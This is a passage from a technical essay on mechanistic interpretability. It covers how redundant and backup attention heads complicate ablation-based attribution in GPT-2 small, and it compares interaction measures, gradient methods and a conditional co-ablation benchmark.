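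The test fails under overdetermination, where several causes operate at once and each would have been enough. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks hit it together, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so by the test neither rock broke it. The test also fails under preemption, where one cause produces the effect before the other can. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle, but by the test it didn't, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway.

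Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. He adds that ordinary ablation would find the primary component and miss only the backup. This is true only if the backup compensates incompletely, because if it restores everything, ablating the primary changes nothing either. The name movers came close to this case, so Wang and colleagues had to identify them by direct effect. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component has a measurable effect.

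Philosophers have not agreed on how to fix the test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption led Lewis to revise his theory fairly radically. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that the way later counterfactual theories handle overdetermination and preemption gives wrong answers in other standard cases.

Interpretability researchers have an advantage here, because they can rerun the same network with any combination of heads removed. Testing every combination of two heads takes four runs. How to summarise the four results remains an open question.

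### One pair of heads, several correct numbers

In a hypothetical network, only two heads affect the logit difference. Head A, the primary, adds 2.5 to it. Head B, a backup in a later layer, adds 0.5 while A is working and 1.7 when A is removed.

| Heads still working | Logit difference | Loss from the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3.0 | – |
| B only | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| A only | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 3.0 |

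The separate losses add up to 1.8 and the joint loss is 3.0, so the interaction is 1.2. Each head's effect grows by this same amount once the other is gone, from 0.5 to 1.7 for B and from 1.3 to 2.5 for A.

| Quantity | A | B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 2.5 | 0.5 | How much does the head write in the intact model? |
| Total effect | 1.3 | 0.5 | How much does the model lose if only this head fails? |
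| Conditional effect | 2.5 | 1.7 | How much does it lose if this head fails after the other has? |
| Shapley value | 1.9 | 1.1 | What is the head's share if the whole 3.0 must be divided? |

Each row measures a different quantity. The total effects leave 1.2 of the joint loss unassigned, while the conditional effects add up to 4.2 because they assign that 1.2 twice. The direct effects happen to add up to 3.0, but they measure only what each head contributes when both are intact, and don't show that B could contribute more.

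The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. To apply it to heads, the researcher removes them one by one in every possible order and averages the loss that each head's removal causes. If A goes first, its removal causes a loss of 1.3, and removing B then causes a further loss of 1.7. If B goes first, the losses are 0.5 for B and 2.5 for A. The averages, 1.9 for A and 1.1 for B, are their Shapley values, and Shapley values always add up to the joint loss. With two heads, each gets its total effect plus half the interaction.

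The equal split is a rule of fairness, and no measurement shows that half of the 1.2 belongs to B. The rule also gives odd results as a description of the intact model. B writes only 0.5 there but gets 1.1, because half of the orders place B in a network without A. The shares also depend on how many heads take part. If two identical heads each suffice for the full 3.0, each gets 1.5. Adding a third identical copy cuts each share to 1.0, although the original two haven't changed.

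That pair of identical heads is the limiting case, a perfect OR, where the output is 3.0 as long as at least one of them works. Ablating either head alone doesn't change the output. The joint loss, the interaction and both conditional effects are all 3.0. A researcher who ablates heads one at a time would record two zeros, the same as for two heads that have nothing to do with the task.

Preemption and overdetermination can also produce the same four outputs. In a second network, A could always write 2.5 and B always write 1.7, with a later component capping the total at 3.0. Ablation would give the same results as in the first network, even though B does not respond when A is ablated. To tell the two networks apart, we need to measure what B writes in the intact model, which is 0.5 in the first network and 1.7 in the second.

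### Substitutes, components in series, and the sign of the interaction

When two heads can replace each other, ablating both has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each alone, because after a single ablation the remaining head compensates for part of the loss.

Unlike heads that can replace each other, components in series have single-ablation effects that add up to more than their joint effect. Suppose one head detects a repeated name and another passes the information on, so that the model scores 3.0 with both and 0 if either is missing. Ablating either head alone lowers the score by 3.0, and so does ablating both. The sum of the single effects, 6.0, counts the same loss twice, so the interaction is 3.0 − 6.0 = −3.0.

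These signs assume that the researcher starts from the intact model and removes heads. They reverse if the researcher starts from nothing and adds heads: A alone adds 2.5 and B alone adds 1.7, but together they add only 3.0, which is 1.2 less than the sum. It is easy to apply an interpretation from one setting to the other by mistake. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, ablates attention heads and a set of MLP components separately and then together, and interprets a joint effect below the sum as redundancy. In its clearest case, the joint effect falls 1.8 short of an expected 7.6. But when components are removed, redundancy makes the joint effect larger than the sum. A shortfall occurs when the components work in series, or when the model is already so damaged that further ablation can do little more.

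A positive interaction doesn't prove that two heads are substitutes, either. In the earlier example of head P and an opponent that stops opposing it once P is ablated, ablating P lowers performance by 0.21, ablating the opponent raises it by 0.29, and ablating both lowers it by 0.21, so the interaction is 0.21 − (0.21 − 0.29) = 0.29. The network with a true substitute has the same interaction, and only the conditional effect differs. After P is ablated, ablating the substitute lowers performance by a further 0.29, while ablating the opponent has no effect.

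### What single-head measurements on the intact model can miss

Two propositions in the preprint by Gong and colleagues support measuring conditional effects. Both have short proofs that readers can check without relying on the preprint's experiments.

The first proposition concerns what they call intact-state information about a head: its activation, the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, and the effect of ablating the head alone. They show that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant head can match on all of it. The proof is a small invented model. Let q be 1 while the primary heads are present and 0 once they are gone. Let b and n be the activations of two other heads, both equal to 1 unless ablated. The part of the output that matters is

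output = q + (1 − q) · b

and n does not appear in it. In the intact model q is 1, so the output is 1 whatever b is. Ablating either head changes nothing, and both derivatives are zero. Any score computed from intact-state information must therefore rate the two heads equally. Now remove the primary heads. The output equals b, so the backup supplies all of it and ablating the backup loses all of it, while ablating the irrelevant head still does nothing.

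This proves that such a case can exist, but it doesn't show that real backup heads are like this, and the labelled backups in GPT-2 small are not fully dormant. The proposition also leaves out some evidence available without removing anything. McDougall and colleagues learned from the weights how backup heads respond to the name movers. In the invented model, a researcher who varied q and b slightly at the same time would discover that they are linked, because their mixed second derivative is −1, but would miss the link by examining heads one at a time.

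### Adding up the interactions

The second proposition says exactly what changes when a head's effect grows. Write L(M) for the loss from ablating a set of heads M. The interaction of a set T is

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |K|) · L(K), summed over all subsets K of T

where |T| is the number of heads in T. For one head, this is just its total effect. For a pair it is L(A, B) − L(A) − L(B), as before. For three heads it is whatever part of the joint loss remains after subtracting the single effects and the pair interactions. A standard result from combinatorics, Möbius inversion, guarantees that the interactions of all the non-empty subsets of M add back up to L(M).

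Now take a candidate head u and a set S of ablated primary heads. The conditional effect of u is L(S and u) − L(S). Writing both terms as sums of interactions, every set without u appears in both and cancels. The sets that remain all contain u:

conditional effect of u = L(u) + Σ I(R and u), summed over all non-empty subsets R of S

So the growth in a head's effect equals the sum of all the interactions that link it to the removed set.

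Pairwise interactions alone would not be enough. Suppose that two heads, A1 and A2, share A's job and write 1.25 each, and that B rises from 0.5 to 1.7 only when both are gone. Ablating B lowers the total by 0.5 in the intact model and by the same amount after the loss of A1 or A2 alone, so both of B's pairwise interactions are zero. B's entire increase of 1.2 appears in the three-way interaction. A1 and A2 have an interaction of −1.2 with each other, because ablating each separately lowers the total by 1.25 but ablating both lowers it by only 1.3. The negative sign comes entirely from B's increase, but it makes A1 and A2 look like components in series, although each works fully without the other.

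With three name movers and one candidate, the sum has seven terms, and computing each one separately would take 16 runs. Computing only their total takes four runs: the intact model, the candidate ablated, the name movers ablated, and all four heads ablated. Gong and colleagues base their proposed scoring method on this reduction in runs.

The identity holds for any quantity that depends on which heads are missing, so it is not evidence about transformers. It is exact for the logit difference, but it gives only the total of a head's interactions. A head can therefore show no growth if its large positive and negative interactions cancel.

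### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe these relations as logic gates, each made up of a receiving component and the components that feed it. In their toy model, two heads each send the value 1, and the receiver applies a function to their sum, x. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

- The AND gate computes ReLU(x − 1), which is 1 only if both heads are active.
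- The OR gate computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is 1 if at least one head is active.
- The ADDER gate computes ReLU(x), with the second head sending 1.5. The output is 2.5 with both heads, and 1 or 1.5 with only one.

The direction of patching determines which gates a researcher finds. Noising runs the model on the normal prompt and replaces one component's activation with its value on a corrupted prompt. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores one component's value from the normal prompt. Noising one input turns off an AND gate but not an OR gate, because the OR gate's other input still works. Denoising one input turns on an OR gate but not an AND gate, which needs both inputs. Both directions find ADDER gates.

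Most methods for finding circuits use noising, so they miss parts of OR gates. A greedy search, which discards connections one at a time, drops the first input it tests because the gate still works without it. The second input then looks essential. The search order determines which input is kept, so repeated runs can return different circuits for the same model.

Chen and colleagues propose running both noising and denoising and comparing the results. They label a connection AND if only noising detects it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. In GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads (which help to detect the repeated name) feeding one S-inhibition head. The AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. This fits the idea that OR gates mark substitutes. However, Chen and colleagues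 acknowledge that their more complete circuits reproduce the model's behaviour no better than ordinary ones, and describe their contribution as largely theoretical.

The categories fit poorly when heads can only partly replace each other. In the capped network, noising A lowers the output by 1.3 and noising B lowers it by 0.5, while denoising A restores 2.5 and denoising B restores 1.7. With a cutoff of 1.0, noising detects only A and denoising detects both. The rule would then classify A as an ADDER connection and B as half of an OR gate with no partner.

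Preemption is a more serious problem for this approach, because denoising restores the value a head had in the intact run. In the network where B's output increases when A fails, the researcher recorded B's activation while A was working, so restoring it contributes only 0.5. A backup that is completely inactive while the primary works would contribute nothing, and denoising would miss it just as noising does. The toy OR gate avoids this problem because both of its heads are always active, which makes it a case of overdetermination. The proof that denoising recovers complete OR gates therefore does not cover a backup head whose output grows after the primary fails.

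### Interactions in mediation analysis

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) treat the difference between the noising and denoising effects as worth measuring. They take their terms from causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. The noising effect is the natural indirect effect, the denoising effect is the pure indirect effect, and their difference is the interaction between a component and everything that bypasses it.

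Assume that on the corrupted prompt neither A nor B writes anything useful. The two versions of the worked example then give different results for B:

| Measurement | A, in either network | B, if it steps up | B, if the output is capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising effect | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Denoising effect | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Noising minus denoising | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |

For substitutes, the difference between noising and denoising is negative, but the interaction between two ablated heads, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure separately, is positive. In the capped network, the same overlap is −1.2 by the first measure and +1.2 by the second.

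In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 resembles head A, with a denoising effect of 2.58 and a noising effect of 0.29. Among the backups, heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, which the 2022 study described as similar to name movers, have smaller noising effects than denoising effects, so something else in the model overlaps with them. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues find that ablating all three name movers changes the effect of each of these heads by at most 0.02. By contrast, head 10.2 resembles the version of head B that contributes more when A is removed. Its noising and denoising effects differ by only 0.07, yet its noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are ablated. Head 11.2 goes from harming the right answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24).

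This agrees reasonably well with Ahmad and colleagues' dose experiment, which used a different intervention. Among the eight labelled backups, 11.2 and 10.2 responded most in that experiment, and 10.1 hardly responded. Head 9.0 is too early in the model to respond to any of the name movers. So a head's presence on the 2022 list is not good evidence that it takes over when the name movers fail.

The data also include clear cases of components in series. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired the S-inhibition heads with the earlier heads that detect the repeated name, and all 36 pairs had a negative interaction. The pairs of S-inhibition heads and negative name movers had positive interactions, although these heads do not replace one another. Removing S-inhibition head 8.6 cuts the harm each negative name mover does by about half. As with the invented opponent, a positive interaction can mean that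 a harmful head has become less harmful.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't recommend switching from noising to denoising. Denoising ranks head 9.9 first among the 144 heads, while noising ranks it twelfth. But denoising places only one of the nine heads that detect and relay the repeated name in the top 26, while noising places all nine there. These heads matter only if later heads can use their signal, and in the corrupted run the later heads lack most of what they need to use it.

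They also prove that the gap disappears when everything downstream responds linearly, and that its maximum size shrinks as the two prompts become more alike. In GPT-2 small, the rankings from noising and denoising correlate at 0.92 when the corrupted IOI prompt swaps the two names, and at 0.51 when it uses three unrelated names. How much two heads appear to overlap therefore depends partly on the prompts.

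### One number per pair, or three numbers per head

A head can be a substitute in one context and a necessary partner in another. A name mover depends on the S-inhibition heads to direct its attention, and backup heads can replace it. If a single signed score averages over contexts, these two relations could cancel out.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each component three numbers, calculated from the gains from adding it to every possible set of the others, including the empty set. Its unique contribution is the smallest gain. Its redundant contribution is the gain from adding it to the empty set minus the smallest gain, and its synergistic contribution is the largest gain minus the gain from adding it to the empty set. In the worked example, A gets 1.3 unique, 1.2 redundant and 0 synergistic, and B gets 0.5, 1.2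 and 0. Two heads in series that score 3.0 together each get 0, 0 and 3.0. With only two heads, the three numbers add no information to the single effects and the interaction, so the method is useful only with more components.

The theorem uses three random on-off inputs and an output of 1 when an odd number of them are on. If any input is missing, the output is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so the entire gain comes from adding the third input. Some standard pair scores are zero for every pair, while others spread the three-way effect across the pairs as values of plus or minus ¼. The three-number method assigns each input a pure synergy of ½.

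In their abstract, Aghilar and colleagues claim that signed pair scores "fundamentally conflate" the three kinds of contribution, but their theorem is narrower. They note that it is not a universal impossibility result and that extending it to other kinds of structure needs separate analysis. The zeros also depend on starting from an empty model. If we instead start from the full model and replace inputs with random values, the expected error is ½ after losing one input and still ½ after losing two, so each pair has an interaction of −½. The three-way term in the decomposition by Gong and colleagues is a single number, and it would also reflect the dependence.

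*Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) credits Williams and Beer with showing in 2010 that a common measure of interaction equals redundancy minus synergy, so a zero can mean that both are absent or that they are equally large. Separating the two requires a definition of redundancy, and researchers have not agreed on one. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) lists the ambiguity in how to define redundancy as a limitation of its own method.

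Aghilar and colleagues also applied their method to ten heads of the IOI circuit, running all 1,024 combinations. Pairs of an induction head and an S-inhibition head averaged 0.383 for synergy and had almost no redundancy, as expected for components in series. The evidence on substitutes is much weaker. In their table, they describe pairs with the same role as dominated by redundancy, but the name movers average 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy, and the S-inhibition heads fit the description even less well. In the introduction, they credit the method with separating out redundant backup heads, but this experiment included none of the eight heads labelled as backups.

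### Which disagreements more data could settle

Much of the apparent conflict is about which quantity to measure. Noising and denoising would give different results even with unlimited prompts and no sampling error, because one starts from a working model and the other from a corrupted one. Total effects and Shapley values would also still differ. A researcher who wants to know whether the model still works without a head needs that head's total effect. A researcher who wants to know which components would produce the behaviour after particular heads fail needs conditional effects, and has to specify the failed heads. Shapley values are appropriate only if there is a reason for the heads' shares to add up to their joint effect. The choice of corrupted prompt also affects which quantity is measured, since it determines what information the ablation removes.

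Other differences come from estimation, and more computation can reduce them. Greedy searches return different circuits in different runs, and Chen and colleagues found that combining noising with denoising made the results more consistent. Gradient methods replace a full ablation with a local approximation. Computing Shapley values or the three-number profiles exactly requires testing every combination of heads. That takes about 67 million runs for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit and far too many for all 144 heads, so researchers must sample. Sampling can bias the result. Aghilar and colleagues point out that a search over only some contexts may miss the one where a head contributes least, and so overstate the head's unique contribution.

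The disagreement about individual backup heads is harder to classify. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers' output entirely and found that the combined total for the eight labelled backups rose. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced that output with output from prompts about other people and found that three of the eight hardly changed. The two interventions may have triggered different responses, in which case both results are correct for the intervention used. Alternatively, a few heads may have produced most of the rise in the total. Measuring each of the eight heads under both interventions, on the same prompts, would distinguish between these explanations.

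## Attribution methods tested on hand-labelled backup heads

An attribution method scores each component of a model by how much it contributes to a behaviour. Researchers often use these scores to decide which heads belong in a circuit, so a method that scores backup heads low will leave them out. Gong and colleagues tested several methods on the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues labelled in GPT-2 small. They ranked the model's heads with each method and measured how well the ranking separates those eight from the rest. The benchmark results below come only from their preprint.

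Most of these methods are meant to avoid running a separate ablation for every component. Ablating heads one at a time takes one run per head, which is practical for 144 heads, but a study of individual neurons at every token position can involve billions of components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion for a 70-billion-parameter model with a 1,024-token input. Methods that use gradients can estimate the effect of ablating each component with only a few passes in total.

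### Estimating an ablation from gradients

Single ablation scores a head by how much the output changes when that head alone is ablated. The basic gradient methods approximate this measurement.

Attribution patching (AtP) estimates this change without making it. Let a be the head's output in the intact model and a′ the value that would replace it. The estimated change in the logit difference is

AtP(h) = (a′ − a) · ∂LD/∂a

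The derivative is the rate at which the logit difference changes when the head's output changes slightly. Multiplying it by a′ − a estimates the effect of the whole replacement by assuming that this rate stays constant. Two forward passes (one on each input) and one backward pass are enough to score all components. For zero ablation, a′ is zero, so the score is gradient times activation, apart from its sign. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the estimate to the connections between components. Averaged over their tasks, it recovered known circuits better than the slower methods they compared it with.

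AtP's estimate is exact only if the network's output changes linearly with the head's output. In the capped network from the discussion of credit, heads A and B together write 4.2, which is above the cap of 3.0. A small change in either head therefore leaves the network's output unchanged, and AtP gives both heads a score of zero. Ablating them one at a time lowers the output by 1.3 for A and 0.5 for B.

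Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient at several points between a and a′. As A's write shrinks from 2.5 to 0, the output stays at 3.0 until the write reaches 1.3, then falls by the same amount as the write. The average slope is 1.3/2.5 = 0.52, and 0.52 × 2.5 gives 1.3, the true loss. The same calculation gives 0.5 for B. In practice researchers average over only a few points. With one point, the method is the same as AtP. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses five to find circuits. Five points don't reproduce the true patching effects accurately, but the resulting circuits behave much like the full model.

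Accuracy improves when the method treats each head separately and uses more points. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared several estimates with real patching on the IOI task in GPT-2. For the five most important components, the average error of attribution patching (AtP) was 18.1% of the range of true effects. Integrated gradients with ten points reduced the error to 3.3%. Zhang and Wang's own correction, which adds a second-derivative term for each head, reduced it to 3.0% when applied in five steps. They trace most of AtP's error to how the rest of the network responds to the change. One head in layer 4 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by AtP.

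This accuracy helps little with backup heads, because the methods estimate the effect of ablating one head in the intact model. In the other version of the worked example, B writes 0.5 while A is working and 1.7 once A is gone, so even a perfect estimate of B's ablation effect is only 0.5. Zhang and Wang's correction also treats one head at a time, so it omits the terms that link a backup to the name movers.

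### Paths that cancel

Kramár and colleagues designed AtP\*, a modified version of AtP, to miss fewer important components. One modification, GradDrop, addresses cancellation between a head's direct and indirect effects. A head may raise the logit difference directly and also cause a later layer to lower it by nearly as much. A small error in estimating either effect can then reduce an important head's score to nearly zero.

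GradDrop computes the scores repeatedly, each time blocking the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream:

1. Run the model once and store its activations.
2. For each of the L layers, hold that layer's contribution fixed, run the backward pass, and compute the AtP score of every component.
3. Take the absolute value of each score, add up the L values for each component, and divide by L − 1.

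The divisor is L − 1 because blocking the layer that contains a head removes that head's contribution, so one of the L values is always zero.

In an invented three-layer network, a head in layer 1 adds 2.5 directly, layer 2 responds by subtracting 2.4, and layer 3 does not respond. Ordinary AtP gives at best 0.1, and overestimating the response by 4% would reduce that to almost 0. GradDrop gives 0 when it blocks layer 1, 2.5 when it blocks layer 2 and 0.1 when it blocks layer 3. These add up to 2.6, and dividing by 2 gives 1.3.

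GradDrop increases the score of a primary head whose contribution self-repair would otherwise hide. It does nothing for a backup head that writes 0.1 and causes no later response, because there is no cancellation to block. Kramár and colleagues say self-repair may cause components to be missed, and they expect GradDrop to reduce the problem somewhat. They found it helped less when they averaged over many prompts, since the cancellation tends to be specific to particular inputs. They checked their rankings against the true patching effect in the intact model, but not against hand-labelled heads.

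The other modification in AtP\* applies to queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention weights. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one position, small changes to these vectors have almost no effect, even if a full replacement would move the attention elsewhere. AtP\* therefore recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. Gong and colleagues score head outputs rather than queries and keys, so they use GradDrop alone.

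### Redundancy inside one head

In *GIM*, Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) identified a form of self-repair within a single attention head. A head uses the softmax function to turn its attention scores into weights that sum to one, so if one score falls, the other positions get more weight.

Suppose a head gives three positions weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The first two carry the same information and have a value of 1 each, and the third has a value of 0, so the output is 0.98. Removing the first score raises the second position's weight to 0.96, so the output falls by only 0.02. Removing the first two scores together reduces the output to zero. The gradient with respect to either of them is about 0.01, so both gradients and ablating one score at a time make the two scores look unimportant.

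Gradient interaction modifications (GIM) leaves the model's forward pass unchanged and makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the weights more evenly. At the temperature of 2 that Edin and colleagues chose, the gradient in this example at least doubles.
- It treats the divisor in LayerNorm as a constant, which removes the effect of rescaling.
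- It divides the gradient by two wherever the network multiplies two computed quantities, so that they share the credit.

Edin and colleagues tested attribution scores on seven models of 1 to 9 billion parameters by ablating the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring parts and measuring the change in output. For internal components, GIM did best in early layers, while integrated gradients did slightly better in middle and late layers. Zhang and Wang found that GIM estimates the effect of patching a single component less accurately than plain AtP on 12 of 13 tasks, with an error of 54.7% on IOI in GPT-2. GIM's scores differ from the patching effect partly by design, because GIM raises scores where redundancy makes that effect small.

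Gong and colleagues did not include GIM in their benchmark, and Edin and colleagues would not want it to give backup heads high scores. They argue that a component deserves credit if it was contributing before the ablation, even if another component was doing the same job, but not if it starts contributing only afterward. In their example, Archduke Franz Ferdinand might have died of cancer later if he had survived Sarajevo, but cancer was not a cause of his death in 1914. By this standard, a dormant backup should get a low score, so a researcher who wants to know what will replace the name movers needs a different score.

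### Conditional co-ablation

Conditional co-ablation (CoAx), the method proposed by Gong and colleagues, measures how much more a head matters once the primary heads are gone. The analyst supplies a primary set S. Let z(M) be the model's logits with the heads in M ablated. The score of a candidate head u is

CoAx(u) = E[z(S) − z(S and u)] − E[z(∅) − z(u)]

The first term is the size of u's conditional effect, and the second is the size of its effect in the intact model. To measure size, Gong and colleagues use the whole output distribution instead of the logit difference. If v is the change in each word's logit and p is the probability of each word in the intact model, then

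E[v] = average over prompts of Σ pᵢ · (vᵢ − v̄)²

where v̄ is the average of v weighted by p. This is the variance of the logit changes, with likely words counting for more. If "Mary" has a probability of 0.5 and only its logit rises by 1, the result is 0.25. If every logit rises by 1, the result is zero, because the probabilities don't change. The formula does not require the right answer.

The algorithm is short:

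1. Run the intact model and store its logits and probabilities.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and compute the size of the change.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and store the new logits.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each candidate in turn and compute the size of the further change.
5. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 4 and rank the candidates from highest to lowest.

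The method uses no gradients. It takes two ablation runs per candidate and one for the primary set, so 141 candidates take 283 runs. With 48 prompts on one GPU, the calculation took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

Because the formula squares the changes, it favours heads that already have a large effect. A head whose effect doubles from 1 to 2 gains 3 points, while one that goes from 0 to 1 gains only 1. A positive score doesn't show that the head helps produce the right answer. For every labelled backup, less than 1% of the squared effect lies in the direction that separates Mary from John. A high score means the head's influence on the model's next word has grown, but separate tests are needed to show whether it has taken over the name movers' job.

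### The two-state comparison does most of the work

In the benchmark, the three name movers form the primary set, which leaves 141 candidate heads. The eight labelled backups are the positives. Gong and colleagues used zero ablation and 96 prompts, and repeated the test with four random samples of prompts. The table shows each method's average ROC-AUC when it scores the heads in the intact model, when it scores them after the name movers have been removed, and when it uses the difference between those two scores.

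| Method | Intact model | Name movers removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 (CoAx) |
| AtP | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| AtP\* (GradDrop only) | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.581 | – | – |

The preprint mainly compares CoAx, at 0.941, with AtP\*, at 0.665, the best of the gradient scores on the intact model. CoAx starts with a list of the name movers, which AtP\* lacks in this comparison. When AtP\* also uses the list and scores both states, it reaches 0.938, and the remaining gap is within the variation between prompt samples. Changing the method within a column moves the result by less than 0.1, whereas going from the intact model to the difference between the two states adds 0.26 to 0.34, so most of the improvement comes from comparing the states.

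The middle column gives each head's ablation score with the name movers removed, which Gong and colleagues call conditional energy. This score is not enough to identify the backups, because many other heads have a large effect with or without the name movers, and they outrank the backups in both cases. Only one labelled backup is in the top eight by conditional energy, compared with four by CoAx. Subtracting the score measured with the name movers intact removes the importance a head already had.

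The difference between two AtP scores may be the better choice when computing time is limited. It needs two forward and two backward passes, against 283 forward passes for CoAx, and still reaches 0.911. Its disadvantage is that the gradient is computed for a chosen output, here the logit difference. Gong and colleagues tested the effect of this in an artificial setting with 100 planted backups and 100 inert units. When they turned the backups' effects away from the direction of the answer, a gradient score taken after removing the primary units fell from 0.95 to 0.59, while CoAx stayed at about 0.90. They did not test the difference between two gradient scores, so it is unclear how sensitive it is to this change.

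Gong and colleagues followed the published conventions for each method, which differ in more than whether gradients are averaged. The low result for integrated gradients therefore doesn't show that averaging gradients makes a ranking worse. For AtP, they took the absolute score on each prompt before averaging across prompts. For integrated gradients, they added the signed scores first, so a head that helps on some prompts and harms on others can end up near zero. They also scaled down one whole attention layer at a time instead of one head.

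The labelled backups rank slightly above the middle under single ablation, although Gong and colleagues describe them as near the bottom. The ROC-AUC is 0.603, which means that a labelled backup outranks 60% of the other heads on average. But none of the eight is in the top 20, so a researcher who kept only the highest-scoring heads would miss them all.

Some details of CoAx affect its score less than the theory might suggest. A version that includes only the pairwise interactions between a candidate and each name mover needs about half as many runs and scores 0.927, so the higher-order interactions add only 0.014 here. Replacing the probability-weighted measure with an ordinary squared distance between logits gives 0.905. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them gives 0.984 and places all eight labelled backups in the top 20. Gong and colleagues keep the subtraction because it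 connects directly to their result on interactions and avoids dividing by effects near zero. They add that the subtraction and division versions do not differ significantly (p = 0.064).

With only eight positives, moving one labelled backup from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the ROC-AUC by 0.125. The scores vary little between prompt samples, by about 0.004 for CoAx, but this variation reflects only the choice of prompts. The 95% bootstrap intervals are much wider, at 0.885 to 0.986 for CoAx and 0.471 to 0.828 for AtP\*. The AtP\* interval includes 0.5, so these data cannot distinguish AtP\* on the intact model from chance.

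### How much the ablation value matters

The choice of replacement value affects single ablation more than it affects CoAx.

| Replacement for the head's output | Single ablation | CoAx |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Value from a random prompt and position | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random noise with matching mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |

Zero ablation, the benchmark's default, is the worst choice for both. With mean ablation, single ablation reaches 0.753, well above the 0.665 presented in the preprint as the best result available from the intact model, and close to the 0.758 that zero ablation reaches after the name movers are removed. Zero ablation probably does worse because zeroing a head also deletes any constant offset that later layers depend on, which would give many irrelevant heads a large effect and push the backups down the ranking.

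CoAx still scores higher than single ablation with every replacement value, but its margin shrinks from 0.338 with zeros to 0.221 with means. The test covers only these two methods, so it is unknown how much the gradient scores would improve with a different replacement value.

### A rule that uses only the layer number

All eight labelled backups are in layers 9 to 11, the last three of the model's twelve, which makes the benchmark easier than it looks. A rule that ranks every head in those layers above every earlier head, and otherwise orders heads at random, has an expected ROC-AUC of 0.906. Of the 133 negatives, 108 are in earlier layers and 25 are in the last three, so each labelled backup ranks above all 108 earlier heads and, on average, half of the other 25, giving 120.5/133. This is higher than every score in the first two columns of the benchmark table and nearly equals the ROC-AUC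 obtained by ranking heads on the difference between two AtP scores.

Gong and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only the 33 candidates in layers 9 to 11. The table adds three other scores from their preprint. The change in direct effect is how much more a head directly adds to the logit difference after the name movers are removed. Co-activation is the correlation, across prompts, between the size of a head's output and the size of the name movers' outputs. The attention score is how strongly a head attends from the last position to the correct name. Co-activation and the attention score require no ablation.

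| Score | All 141 candidates | Layers 9 to 11 only |
|---|---|---|
| CoAx | 0.941 | 0.909 |
| Change in direct effect | 0.971 | 0.887 |
| Attention to the right name | 0.96 | 0.788 |
| Co-activation | 0.93 | 0.776 |
| AtP\* (GradDrop only) | 0.665 | 0.739 |
| Single ablation | 0.603 | 0.691 |
| Layer rule | 0.906 | 0.5 |

On the full list, two scores that require no ablation, co-activation and the attention score, do about as well as CoAx. This is consistent with the preprint's proof that information from the intact model can miss a dormant backup, because the proof concerns information about one head at a time. Both scores also use knowledge about the primary heads. Co-activation compares each head with the name movers, and the attention score relies on prior knowledge of what name movers attend to.

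Restricting the candidates to layers 9 to 11 separates the methods more clearly. Co-activation and the attention score fall to just under 0.8, so much of their success on the full list came from ranking late heads highly. CoAx falls by only 0.03. AtP\* and single ablation improve because both tend to rank early heads highly, and those heads are now excluded. These results are the better evidence that removing the name movers reveals something the intact model does not. Gong and colleagues do not report the difference between two gradient scores for this shorter list, so the near-tie between AtP\* and CoAx may not hold there.

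### The labels as ground truth

Some of CoAx's advantage may come from its resemblance to the procedure that produced the 2022 labels, which the benchmark treats as correct. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct effects after removing the three name movers. CoAx removes the same three heads on the same task and looks for heads that have gained influence. Single ablation and the intact gradient scores don't use the model with all three heads removed.

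The change in direct effect resembles that procedure even more closely, and it scores 0.971 on the original labels, compared with 0.941 for CoAx with its default settings. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore report the result separately. CoAx resembles the procedure only partly, since it uses total effects on all words, while the original study used direct effects on two names.

The list also leaves out heads that already had another label, such as the negative name mover 10.7. A method that ranks 10.7 highly because the head's contribution rises after the knockout scores lower, even though it measured the rise correctly. Three of the eight positives hardly responded to losing the name movers under the ablation method Vaidyanathan and colleagues used. A method with a perfect ROC-AUC would agree with the 2022 list, including its arbitrary choices.

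#### A second list made without removing anything

To avoid this circularity, Gong and colleagues built another reference set from the intact model alone:

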